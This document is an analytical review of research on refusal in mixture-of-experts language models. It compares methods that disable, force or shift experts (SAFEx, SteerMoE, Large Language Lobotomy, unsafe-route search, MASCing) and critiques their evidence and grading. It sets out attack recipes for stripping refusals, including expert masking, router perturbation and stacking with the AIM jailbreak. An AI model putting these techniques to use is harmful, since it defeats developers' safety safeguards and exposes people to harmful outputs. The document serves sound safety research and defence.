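Disabling a small group of experts can make an MoE model refuse less often. In the best-known case, disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut refusals of harmful requests from 93.6% to 71.6%. Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) reported this in *SAFEx*, named after their method for finding such experts. This is fairly good evidence that some experts matter more to refusal than others, but weaker evidence that refusal depends on them, because the model still refused most harmful requests and the researchers did not disable random experts for comparison.

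### How SAFEx selects experts

SAFEx uses three groups of prompts. The first contains ordinary harmful requests from existing test sets, spread evenly over categories such as fraud and illegal activities. The second contains jailbreaks, which are the same requests reworded or reframed to get past the model's refusal training. The third contains harmless requests.

For each group, the method counts how often the router selects each expert. Suppose a set $X$ contains $N$ prompts, prompt $i$ involves $T_i$ tokens, and the router selects expert $e$ for $n_i(e)$ of them. The expert's activation frequency is

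$$f_e(X) = \frac{n_1(e) + \dots + n_N(e)}{T_1 + \dots + T_N}$$

An expert's frequency is the share of tokens that it processes. For each token, the router in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts, so the average expert has a frequency of 6.25%. In Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8, the average is 25%.

The count covers the model's reply as well as the prompt, and refusals contain different words from answers. An expert that often processes apologies would therefore score highly on refused requests, even if the refusal was effectively determined before that expert ran.

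Some experts might also rank highly only because of a few unusual prompts. To guard against this, Lai and colleagues draw $K$ samples from each group, list the most frequently selected experts in each sample, and keep only those that appear on every list:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(X) = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \text{Top-}N_e\big(f_e(X^{(k)})\big)$$

$N_e$ is the length of each list. If three samples give the lists {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 7} and {1, 2, 3}, the method keeps experts 1 and 2. The researchers call this stability-based expert selection, after a statistical technique for finding variables that matter across many subsamples. The method reduces sampling noise, but it can't remove an expert that ranks highly in every sample for a reason unrelated to harm, such as handling common English words.

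### Separating detection from control

SAFEx then compares the stable lists for ordinary harmful requests and for jailbreaks. It treats experts on both lists as detecting harmful content, and experts on the first list only as controlling the response:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{detect}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{harmful}) \cap \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{jailbreak})$$

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{control}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{harmful}) \setminus \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{jailbreak})$$

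The reasoning is that a jailbreak is still a harmful request, so experts that detect harm should be active in both groups. A successful jailbreak prevents refusal, so experts that produce refusals should become less active.

Suppose the top experts are {1, 2, 3, 4} on harmful requests and {1, 2, 5, 6} on jailbreaks. SAFEx labels 1 and 2 as detection experts and 3 and 4 as control experts. Suppose also that the top experts on harmless requests are {1, 3, 4, 7}. Experts 3 and 4 may simply process short, plainly worded requests, which jailbreaks replace with longer and stranger text. SAFEx would still assign the same labels, because neither formula uses the harmless group.

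This seems to be a real problem in Mixtral. Lai and colleagues plot ten of its most active experts for each group of requests, and six of the ten for harmful requests also appear in the plot for harmless ones. Eight of the ten are missing from the jailbreak plot, as control experts would be, but five of those eight appear in the harmless plot. The researchers also observe that routing on harmless requests resembles routing on ordinary harmful ones. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the harmful and harmless plots share only two or three experts. The plots don't show whether SAFEx's final control experts have this problem, because Mixtral's control group contains only two experts and the full lists must be longer than the plots.

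A strict cutoff adds another source of error. An expert could qualify for the harmful list with a frequency of 30.1% and just miss the jailbreak list with 29.9%, and SAFEx would classify it as a control expert. The contrast score in the SteerMoE method avoids this by comparing the two frequencies directly.

The jailbreak group also includes the 45.2% of jailbreaks that Qwen3-30B-A3B refused, so experts that produce refusals should often have been active there too. Comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones would be a more direct way to look for control experts.

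SAFEx also cannot identify a shared expert that helps control the response. Shared experts process every token, so if SAFEx counted them at all, it would put them on both lists and classify them as detection experts.

### Testing the detection experts with probes

To test the detection group, Lai and colleagues trained a linear probe on each expert's output, averaged over the prompt's tokens, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. For comparison, they trained probes on five random experts from nearby positions in the model. *SAFEx* reports that on a separate test set, the detection experts' probes scored higher on accuracy and the other measures in every model.

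This comparison may favour the detection experts because the router selects them so often. In a 20-token prompt, an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would process one or two tokens, while one selected for 40% of tokens would process eight. If the averages include only tokens routed to the expert, the second expert gives the probe much more information, whether or not it specialises in harm. Random experts with similar selection frequencies would have made a better comparison.

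Even a fair comparison would show only that these experts' outputs contain information about harm. As in dense models, that information need not affect whether the model refuses.

### Disabling the control experts

To test the control group, the researchers disabled its experts by setting their router scores to $-\infty$. The softmax then gives them a weight of zero, and the router selects the next-best experts instead.

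In the earlier example with router scores of 1, −1, 2 and 0, the layer used experts 3 and 1. With expert 3 disabled, it uses experts 1 and 4, and the output becomes

$$y = 0.67\,E_1(x) + 0.24\,E_4(x)$$

When expert 3 is removed, expert 1's weight rises from 0.24 to 0.67, and expert 4 contributes for the first time. A change in refusal might therefore come from either of these effects as well as from the loss of expert 3.

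The table shows results from the June 2025 version of *SAFEx*. Refusal rates are percentages of harmful requests, and the last column gives the refusal rate for jailbreaks with no experts disabled.

| Model | Experts disabled | Routed experts in total | Refusals before | Refusals after | Fall in points | Refusals under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6 | 71.6 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
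| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4 | 65.0 | 22.4 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2 | 64.4 | 20.8 | 52.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8 | 51.2 | 19.6 | 47.0 |

The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *SAFEx* reports the same result for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 22% reduction in the refusal rate after disabling 12 of 6,144 experts. The drop is 22 percentage points, or 23.5% of the original rate.

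Twelve experts are only 0.2% of the total, but they may account for a larger share of selections, because SAFEx looks for experts that the router selects often. Each token in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 altogether. Even if the router selected all 12 for every token, they would make up only 3.1% of those selections, which is a small share for a fall of 22 points.

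SAFEx also selected 15 control experts in the same model without the repeated sampling, and disabling them lowered refusals by only 7 points, to 86.6%. This is evidence that the larger fall did not come just from disabling a dozen or so experts. However, both sets came from comparing harmful requests with jailbreaks, and the 15 may have processed fewer tokens than the 12. Disabling randomly chosen, equally active experts from the same layers would show whether the 12 matter more for refusal than other experts.

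The conference slides for *SAFEx* also mention random experts only in connection with the probes. This omission matters because disrupting the routing can lower refusal even without targeting particular experts. Fang (2026), in *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), replaced learned routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B with random selection, and refusals fell from 100% to 8.4%. That change is much more drastic than disabling 12 experts and probably damaged the model in many other ways, but it shows that a fall in refusals is not enough to identify experts as specialised for safety.

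A model's refusal rate can fall without the model giving more harmful answers. Incoherent replies could replace some of the refusals, as happened when Marbut and colleagues steered GPT-OSS.

The NeurIPS version adds an experiment that changes the experts' weights. Lai and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small update to a model's weights, to produce "safe" and "toxic" updates for selected experts, then added the safe update or subtracted the toxic one. According to the *SAFEx* slides, changing only a small subset of experts significantly improved refusal of adversarial prompts. This shows that changing these experts can strengthen refusal, but not that refusal normally depends on them, because other experts might work equally well after the same training.

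### Frequency and gradient scores in Mixtral

Frequency is only one way to score an expert. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, compared it with a score based on gradients. The gradient score estimates how much a slight change to an expert's router weights would alter the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For expert $e$, with router weights $W_{e,1}, \dots, W_{e,d}$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, it is roughly

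$$G_e = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{e,j}}\right|$$

The router might select an expert often even though its exact score matters little, or select it rarely but at points where a small change in that score would have a large effect.

Siddiky ran 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts through Mixtral and ranked its 256 experts by selection frequency and by gradient-based importance. By frequency, the top 174 experts accounted for 80% of selections on harmful prompts, and the top 176 did on harmless ones. Perfectly even routing would require 205. By gradient, the top 92 experts accounted for 80% of importance on harmful prompts, and the top 94 did on harmless ones. Importance was thus more concentrated than selection, but about equally so for both kinds of prompt.

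The two scores also pointed to different parts of the model. Routing was most selective in layers 8 to 15, while the gradient scores rose sharply towards the last layer. Eight of the ten experts with the highest gradient scores were the same for harmful and harmless prompts, compared with three of the ten most frequently selected. This is probably because the gradient score measures sensitivity to predicting text in general. Calculating it from the probability of a refusal instead of the loss would make it more relevant to safety.

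Siddiky then looked for experts that favoured one kind of prompt. By frequency, 216 of the 256 experts showed no clear preference, 22 favoured harmless prompts and 18 favoured harmful ones. By gradient, the counts were 245, 6 and 5. These numbers depend on thresholds that Siddiky chose after inspecting the same data, and with 10 prompts per group, some of the apparent preferences are probably due to chance. Others may reflect subject matter, since Zhang, Li and colleagues found that topic largely determines routing (*Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, 2026). SAFEx's comparison of harmful requests with jailbreaks is less prone to that problem because both groups cover the same topics.

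The small number of specialised experts may be specific to Mixtral's design. Marbut and colleagues also found few apparent safety experts in Mixtral using routing counts. They suggest that each expert has to handle many kinds of text because Mixtral has only eight large experts per layer.

In the last experiment, Siddiky disabled five experts at a time and tested the model on 100 harmful prompts. With the experts selected by frequency, the number of refusals and other unhelpful replies fell from 24 to 14. With those selected by gradient, it fell from 34 to 22. Yet the experts in both sets were more active on harmless prompts. If refusal depended on experts more active on harmful prompts, disabling either set should have had little effect.

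One possible explanation is that experts can support refusal without being more active on harmful prompts. Another is that disabling almost any five experts weakens refusal in Mixtral. Siddiky did not try disabling random experts or those more active on harmful prompts, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The numbers are also noisy. The two unmodified runs differed by 10 refusals, about as much as the interventions changed the count. Siddiky also compared replies to each prompt, which helps separate real effects from noise. In the frequency experiment, 18 prompts went from refused to answered and 8 went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. In the gradient experiment the split was 15 to 3, which would occur less than 1% of the time, so that result is unlikely to be pure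 noise. Incoherent replies probably don't explain it either, since Siddiky counted unhelpful replies together with refusals.

### Whether MoE models are more fragile than dense ones

Lai and colleagues argue that dependence on a few experts makes MoE models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their main evidence is a comparison within the Qwen3 family. Under jailbreaks, the refusal rate of the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B fell by 48.4 points, from 93.6% to 45.2%. The refusal rate of the dense Qwen3-32B fell by 27.8 points, from 92.6% to 64.8%.

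Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, while the dense model uses all of its roughly 32 billion. The dense model might resist jailbreaks better simply because it applies about ten times as many parameters, and therefore more computation, to each token.

Fang instead compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-4B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token, and got the opposite result. Attacks based on fixed templates succeeded 6.9% of the time against the MoE model and 17.7% against the dense one. With PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly revises the attack, the rates were 20.0% and 44.0%. Fang reports that the two models had the same training data and safety training.

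Matching active parameters also biases the comparison, because it gives the MoE model many more total parameters. Whether the MoE model looks more or less fragile therefore depends on the choice of dense model. Each comparison uses only one pair of models, so there is little basis for a general claim in either direction.

The other MoE models in *SAFEx* also varied widely. Under jailbreaks, Mixtral's refusal rate fell by 23.8 points, less than that of the dense Qwen3-32B. But Mixtral started from a lower rate, and the two models lost similar proportions of their original refusals, 34% for Mixtral and 30% for Qwen3-32B. Mixtral uses 12.9 billion parameters per token, while the three MoE models whose rates fell further use about 3 billion each. That fits the idea that active parameters matter, although the models also differ in their training.

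Even if MoE models prove more fragile, reliance on a few experts might not be the cause. In all four models, jailbreaks reduced refusal further than disabling the control experts did. The difference was only 4.2 points in Mixtral but 26.4 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so losing those experts alone does not reproduce the effect of a jailbreak. A more direct test would be to force the router to keep selecting the control experts during a jailbreak and check whether the model starts refusing again.

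## Changing refusal by switching experts on or off

Researchers can make MoE models refuse much less often by changing which experts the router selects. Similar changes to random experts have much smaller effects. One method, MASCing, uses the same kind of change to make models harder to jailbreak. The success rates of the attacks can be misleading. When one group graded the replies for coherence and usefulness as well as harm, about three quarters of the apparent successes no longer counted as successes.

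### Ten experts in DeepSeek-R1

Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) describe an early experiment in *Mixture of Tunable Experts*. They put 756 questions to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which has 14,848 routed experts in 58 layers and selects eight per layer for each token. Every question followed the same template, about what happened at a given time and place. R1 refused some questions, many of them about places in China, answered others with stock facts, and reasoned through the rest.

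The researchers ranked experts by how many more prompt tokens each processed, on average, for refused questions than for the others, and disabled the top ten. Because they counted only prompt tokens, the wording of the refusals could not affect the ranking, unlike in SAFEx.

When the router selected one of the ten experts, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the remaining weights, so no other expert took its place. This avoids the ambiguity of SAFEx's masking, which brings in the next-best expert.

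R1 then answered about 40% of the questions it had refused, and did not start refusing any of the others. Disabling ten random experts changed only about 9% of the refusals. SAFEx lacked this kind of comparison. The comparison is limited because the researchers report only one random set, and those experts probably processed fewer tokens than the ten chosen partly for being active.

Disabling the same ten experts reversed 52% of refusals on 1,360 further prompts about sensitive topics. This evidence does not establish Dahlke and colleagues' conclusion that these experts represent refusal in general, because the prompts came from collections of topics that are politically sensitive in China. Some of the ten may process text about China. R1 also stopped refusing a question about the Berlin Wall, which suggests that subject matter is not the whole explanation. However, the researchers did not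 report a test on ordinary harmful requests such as fraud.

Any reply that was not a refusal counted as an answer, even if it did not address the question. For example, when asked what had happened at the Berlin Wall yesterday, the modified R1 described the wall's fall in 1989.

Forcing the ten experts on had a weaker effect. R1 then refused about 10% of the questions it had previously answered without reasoning, and 3.6% of those it had reasoned through. Disabling the experts did not lower R1's overall performance on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks. Its coding score rose from 7.44 to 8.56, but that may be noise because each category has so few tasks.

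### How SteerMoE chooses and switches experts

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, introduced SteerMoE, which can steer a model towards or away from refusal. They took harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with human safety labels, and paired each prompt with two replies, a stock refusal and the unsafe answer from the dataset. They then ran the model on both versions and recorded which experts the router selected for the reply tokens.

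If the router selects expert $e$ for $A_e$ of the $N$ reply tokens of each kind, the expert's score is the difference between its two activation rates:

$$\Delta_e = \frac{A_e^{\text{safe}}}{N^{\text{safe}}} - \frac{A_e^{\text{unsafe}}}{N^{\text{unsafe}}}$$

In SteerMoE, an expert that is active on 300 of 1,000 safe tokens and 180 of 1,000 unsafe tokens gets a score of 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. To make the model safer, SteerMoE switches on the experts with the most positive scores and switches off those with the most negative. It does the reverse to make the model less safe.

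Using the same prompt in both versions prevents differences between requests from affecting the score, but the wording of the replies can still affect it, as in SAFEx. Forcing on an expert that only processes apologies might produce more refusals by making apologetic words more likely, even though other parts of the model normally determine whether it refuses.

SteerMoE first converts the router scores to logarithms of the weights the router assigns to experts, so that layers with different score ranges are comparable. It then switches an expert on by setting its score slightly above the highest in the layer, or off by setting it slightly below the lowest.

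In the earlier example with router scores of 1, −1, 2 and 0, the converted scores are −1.44, −3.44, −0.44 and −2.44, and the router normally selects experts 3 and 1. Switching on expert 4 raises its score to just above −0.44, so the router selects experts 4 and 3 instead, with about half the weight each. If SteerMoE instead switches off expert 3, the router selects experts 1 and 4, as with SAFEx's masking.

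Fayyaz and colleagues call this soft steering because an expert they switch on shares the weight with other experts. The method is still rigid in that it applies the change to every token, whether or not the expert is suited to it.

### SteerMoE's results in both directions

The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, marked as safe. Each cell gives three rates, for the model steered towards unsafe behaviour, unsteered, and steered towards safe behaviour. The last column adds AIM, a jailbreak prompt that asks the model to play an amoral character.

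| Model | TDC2023 | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench | StrongREJECT with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62 / 98 / 100 | 88 / 100 / 100 | 74 / 100 / 100 | 5 / 7 / 27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80 / 100 / 100 | 84 / 100 / 100 | 92 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 39 / 74 / 77 | 25 / 66 / 80 | 52 / 82 / 86 | 8 / 12 / 17 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 89 / 99 / 98 | 99 / 100 / 100 | 95 / 100 / 100 | 12 / 93 / 97 |

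The largest improvement in safety was 20 points, for Qwen3-30B-A3B on StrongREJECT with AIM, but 73% of its replies were still unsafe. Three of the four models already scored at or near 100% on tests of plain harmful requests, so they had little room to improve. Mixtral had more room and gained between 3 and 14 points on these tests.

The largest fall without a jailbreak was 41 points, for Mixtral on MaliciousInstruct. The fall of 100 points was for GPT-OSS-120B on StrongREJECT with the AIM jailbreak.

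Fayyaz and colleagues then tested the attacks separately and together on 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-OSS-120B gave safe replies to all of them under AIM alone, 90% under SteerMoE alone, and none under both. For Phi-3.5-MoE, the figures were 96%, 94% and zero. One possible explanation is that refusal depends on a threshold, and each attack alone moves the model closer to it without crossing it. If so, a model that keeps refusing under one attack may have little margin against a second.

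Steering did not cause over-refusal on 100 harmless requests with alarming verbs, such as a question about how to "capture" precious moments. Every model complied with all of them in every condition, which suggests that the test was too easy to reveal small changes. Fluency on harmless prompts stayed between 96% and 100% in these four models. However, fluent text can still be wrong. In a later test by another group, steering towards unsafe behaviour lowered average MMLU accuracy from 69.9% to 59.0%.

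### Refusal as a sequence of routing choices

SteerMoE treats each expert separately and ignores token order. In *Large Language Lobotomy* (2026), te Lintelo, Wu and Picek instead assume that refusal depends on a sequence of routing choices. They paired each of 390 harmful prompts with a harmless version that changed as few words as possible, for example by asking how to make a cake instead of a bomb. They then trained an LSTM, a small recurrent network, to classify prompts as harmful or harmless based on the list of experts that the router selected for each token.

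The routing differed most at the last few tokens, even when those tokens were identical in both versions. In one pair, the LSTM's predicted probability of refusal was 99% after the question mark of the harmful prompt and 9% after that of the harmless one. Attention can carry information about the whole request to that token, and the router responds to that information.

The researchers used the LSTM's gradients to estimate how much each expert contributed to its prediction. They disabled experts in order of estimated contribution and checked the model's replies, stopping when it gave a harmful answer or became incoherent. Across eight models, the average attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 70.4%. Disabling the same number of random experts raised it to only 16.9%, which is good evidence that the ranking contains information about refusal.

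The ranking may not isolate refusal. The LSTM learned to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it may have found experts that detect harm or process dangerous subjects. The 70.4% average success rate also depends heavily on repeated checking, which gives each request many chances to succeed. When the researchers disabled a fixed share of the top-ranked experts all at once, the average never exceeded 27.5%.

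The attack disabled many experts, which does not fit well with the idea that refusal depends on a small group. On average, it disabled 19.5% of a model's routed experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it disabled 11.4%, or about 700 experts, while SAFEx disabled 12 and had a much smaller effect. In Mixtral, it had to disable 47.7%. *GateBreaker* (2025) also suggests that there may be no dedicated safety expert.

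Some experts also seem to support both refusal and ordinary language. Phi-3.5-MoE became incoherent before it gave many harmful answers, and its attack success rate reached only 29.4%. Across all eight models, average accuracy on five language and reasoning tests fell by 3.5 points, but averages can hide larger losses on individual tests. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 82.0% to 64.8% on one test, but its average fell by only 0.5 points because a rise from 56.3% to 75.8% on another test offset that loss.

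### Searching for unsafe routes

In *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for "unsafe routes", combinations of expert choices across layers that lead the model to answer a harmful request, rather than starting with safety experts. Their method doesn't need examples of safe and unsafe behaviour to compare.

They first measured how much each layer's router matters. For a harmful request, they repeatedly replaced the router's selection with a random set of experts and recorded the probability that the reply would begin with an agreeing word. If $p$ is the original probability and $p_s$ is the probability in trial $s$, the score for the layer is

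$$\max_s\,\big(\log p_s - \log p\big)$$

One layer in Mixtral had the highest average score, 8.60, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by about 5,400. If the original probability were one in a million, though, the new one would be only about 0.5%. Taking the maximum also favours trials that scored high by chance. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking layers than for measuring how close the model is to complying.

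Changing the five highest-ranked routers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, in the same way for every request, raised attack success on JailbreakBench from 15% to 79%. Average success over four models rose from 16% to 55%. In a more thorough search, Jiang and colleagues tried random changes token by token and layer by layer, keeping any that made a harmful reply more likely. Average success then reached 90% on JailbreakBench and 98% on AdvBench.

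These results show that unsafe routes exist in all four models, but they are weaker evidence about where refusal normally comes from. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each MoE layer sends each token to 6 of 64 experts, which allows about 75 million combinations. A search through so many possibilities might find a way around refusal even if every expert contributed equally to refusal.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that safety training reaches some experts much more than others, so an unusual route can pass through experts that learned little about refusing. They did not measure how much safety training each expert received. They found that adding a learned defensive prompt reduced the success rate of the five-router attack on DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 79% to 16%, so much of the model's ability to refuse must survive those routing changes. The same prompt reduced the success rate of the thorough search only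 from 94% to 90%.

### A learned mask that can strengthen safety

*MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar assumption to *Large Language Lobotomy*, but it shifts router scores instead of disabling experts. The method trains an LSTM on the router scores of all experts, including those the router did not select, then searches for a small set of changes to those scores that would make the LSTM predict the desired behaviour. It adds the resulting fixed mask to the scores only while the model reads the prompt, and the model writes its reply with ordinary routing.

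For token $t$ at layer $l$, the new scores are

$$g'_{t,l} = g_{t,l} + \alpha\,\sigma_l\,S_l$$

where $S_l$ contains one number per expert, $\sigma_l$ is the usual spread of scores in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength.

Suppose a layer selects two of four experts and the mask adds 0.5 to expert 4's score. If a token's scores are 1, −1, 2 and 0, expert 4 rises to 0.5 and the router still selects experts 3 and 1. If the scores are 1, −1, 2 and 0.8, expert 4 rises to 1.3 and replaces expert 1. The mask therefore changes the selection only when the scores of selected and unselected experts were already close, whereas SteerMoE would force expert 4 on for both tokens.

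The main test was defence against jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. A defence counted as successful if every reply was coherent and Llama-Guard-3-8B marked it as safe. The mask raised the average success rate across seven models from 52.5% to 83.9%. Gains ranged from Phi-3.5-MoE's, from 57.6% to 80.8%, to Qwen3-30B-A3B's, from 47.2% to 89.2%. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 attack three of the models adaptively, after telling it that a mask was in place. The mask raised the average defence rate for these models from 30.7% to 74.3%.

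Steering also increased refusals of harmless reasoning questions by 3.3 points on average and reduced accuracy on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following by 3.8 points. The steered models often gave safe replies on the same topic rather than outright refusals, so the defence rates do not measure refusal alone.

MASCing has unusually good controls. Te Lintelo and colleagues moved the mask's values to random experts and retested two models. The defence success rate fell slightly below the unsteered rate in both, so the benefit probably did not come from disturbing the router in general. Shuffling the order of tokens when training the LSTM also produced much weaker masks. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the success rate was 57.7% instead of 89.2%. This suggests that the order of routing choices contains useful information that is lost in simple counts.

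It is less clear what the LSTM learned. Its safe examples were single harmful requests that the models refused, while its unsafe examples were multi-turn conversations that had led to harmful replies. The mask might work partly by making the model process a long conversation more like a direct request, which it already refuses. The mask would still be a useful defence, but its success would not show that the chosen experts produce refusals.

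SteerMoE averaged 58.4% on the same defence test, barely above the score without steering. When te Lintelo and colleagues kept MASCing's approach but forced the chosen experts on or off as SteerMoE does, the average was 69.0%. This suggests that more than half of MASCing's advantage over SteerMoE comes from shifting scores gently instead of forcing experts on or off, and the rest from choosing different experts.

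A mask can also be trained to weaken one kind of refusal. In four models, such a mask raised compliance with requests for adult content from 52.6% to 82.0%, while harmful answers to unrelated requests rose by only 2.7 points. Different kinds of refusal may therefore depend on partly different routing choices. Similarly, in dense models, removing a direction computed from one category of refusals leaves most others in place.

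### Grading the answers for quality

The strongest criticism of expert switching comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*. They retested SteerMoE and SAFEx on five models with harmful requests from JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, and counted successes at three levels:

- **Raw:** the HarmBench classifier marks the reply as harmful.
- **Valid:** the reply is also readable text, without empty, repetitive or garbled output.
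- **High-quality:** GPT-4o also gives it at least 4 out of 5 for staying on topic and being specific.

The table gives the percentage of requests that met each standard.

| Model | SteerMoE, raw | SteerMoE, valid | SteerMoE, high-quality | SAFEx, raw | SAFEx, valid | SAFEx, high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 56.0 | 28.5 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 31.5 | 14.0 | 37.0 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
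| OLMoE | 64.5 | 37.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.0 | 20.5 | 6.5 | 20.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 28.5 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average | 47.1 | 26.6 | 12.9 | 28.9 | 12.4 | 6.6 |

The classifier marked about 47 of SteerMoE's replies to 100 harmful requests as harmful. Around 20 of those were unreadable and another 14 were readable but vague or off topic, which left 13 that were readable, specific and on topic. This is consistent with SteerMoE's high fluency scores, because Fayyaz and colleagues measured fluency on harmless prompts.

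The strictest standard seems to match human judgement best. Three of the researchers labelled 150 replies, and the standard agreed with their majority verdict 94.7% of the time. A looser standard that required only a harmful and readable reply agreed 76.7% of the time, mostly because it counted too many replies as successes. The labels are not independent, since Zhang and colleagues designed the grading and were promoting a rival method. That method retrains a few experts without directly changing the router, and it scored 50.5% under the strictest standard.

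Their explanation is that routing depends mainly on a request's topic. Forcing tokens through other experts may stop the refusal, but those experts are poorly suited to the subject, so the answer is worse. In one of their examples, a model asked about a weapon wrote about a flour bomb instead. The ability tests fit this explanation, since SAFEx lowered average MMLU accuracy by 24.5 points, more than twice as much as SteerMoE did.

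MASCing provides some independent support. In a test that counted incoherent replies as failures, forcing experts on or off worked less well than shifting their scores. The DeepSeek-R1 result is also consistent with this, since disabling ten experts without replacing them left the MT-Bench scores largely intact, although ten experts are a very small part of that model.

None of these results shows that a mismatch between the experts and the topic ruins the answers. Forcing the same experts on every token might damage a reply even if they suited the topic. A direct test would compare experts that normally handle the request's topic with equally active experts that do not, and grade both sets of answers the same way.

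The retest does not cover the later attacks. Human checks in *Large Language Lobotomy* removed replies made up of repeated random words or characters, but not vague or off-topic ones, so its 70.4% figure would probably fall under stricter grading. The result from the thorough search for unsafe routes might fall less, because a second model checked each answer for quality during the search.

Results for the same method also vary widely between research groups. On OLMoE, Jiang and colleagues measured 14% attack success for SteerMoE and 7% for SAFEx, while Zhang and colleagues measured raw rates of 64.5% and 47.0%. The two groups used different requests, judges and set-ups, but the gap is large enough that neither pair of numbers is a reliable estimate of how vulnerable OLMoE is.

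### The access these methods need

All these methods require reading and changing the router's choices or scores while the model runs. This is possible with downloaded weights but not through an ordinary chat service or API. MASCing assumes that the developer has this access and the attacker does not.

Anyone who can switch experts in an open model can usually also fine-tune it or remove its refusal direction. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek therefore argue that publishing their attack adds little risk. Expert switching would be a greater concern for hosted models if a prompt alone could produce the same routing. Fayyaz and colleagues raise this possibility, and *Large Language Lobotomy* outlines how an attacker might use an open model to design such prompts for a closed one, but neither study tested it.

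## Whether refusal lies in the routing or inside the experts

Switching experts on or off can stop an MoE model from refusing, but that does not show how refusal arises under normal routing. In one of the two main accounts, the router sends harmful requests to experts that specialise in refusing. In the other, the router chooses experts by the content of a request, and refusal arises inside whichever experts handle that content. Disabling the right experts would weaken refusal under either account, but the router responds to harm only under the first.

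Current evidence favours the view that refusal arises inside the experts and that most routing does not cause it, though a few routing changes may contribute. This matters for defence because protecting the routes would protect refusal only if refusal depended on them. If it arises inside the experts, someone could remove it by altering the experts' weights without changing the routes.

### Measuring a change in routing

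The main experiments compare the router's weights on two texts. For each token and layer, those weights form a list of positive numbers that sum to one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such lists, $P$ and $Q$, are:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

It is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they give weight to entirely different experts. The researchers probably used base 2 logarithms, because one of the values below is higher than 0.693, the maximum with natural logarithms.

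A small divergence between routing weights does not guarantee that a layer selects the same experts. Suppose a layer has two experts and selects the one with the higher weight. If the weights move from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), the divergence is 0.029 and the layer switches experts. If they move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is larger, at 0.091, but the layer keeps the same expert.

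Expert overlap measures selection more directly. The researchers add up each expert's weight over all tokens in a text, take the eight experts with the highest totals in each layer, and count how many of these two texts share. They then average the counts over layers, which gives a score from 0 to 8. Because the totals pool all tokens, this measure can miss a change that affects only a few.

### Three routing probes

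Zhang and colleagues report three probes in *RASET*. The same numbers appear in *RARE*, which has most of the same authors, so it is not an independent replication.

In the first probe, the researchers fed the model a ready-made refusal and a ready-made compliant answer to each harmful prompt, and compared the routing on the reply tokens. As a control, they compared the routing on refusals of different harmful prompts.

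| Model | Overlap, refusal and compliance on one prompt | Overlap, refusals of different prompts | Divergence, refusal and compliance on one prompt | Divergence, refusals of different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.0434 | 0.2466 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.0135 | 0.3491 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.0054 | 0.0309 |

In all three models, changing the reply altered the routing less than changing the prompt did. This is surprising given earlier work, cited by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, that ties routing closely to each token's identity. That work would predict the opposite, because a refusal and an answer share few words, while refusals of different requests tend to be worded alike.

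The probe cannot detect whether the router sent the prompt to refusal experts before the reply began. Both runs begin with the same prompt, and these models process text from left to right, so the routing on the prompt must be identical in both runs.

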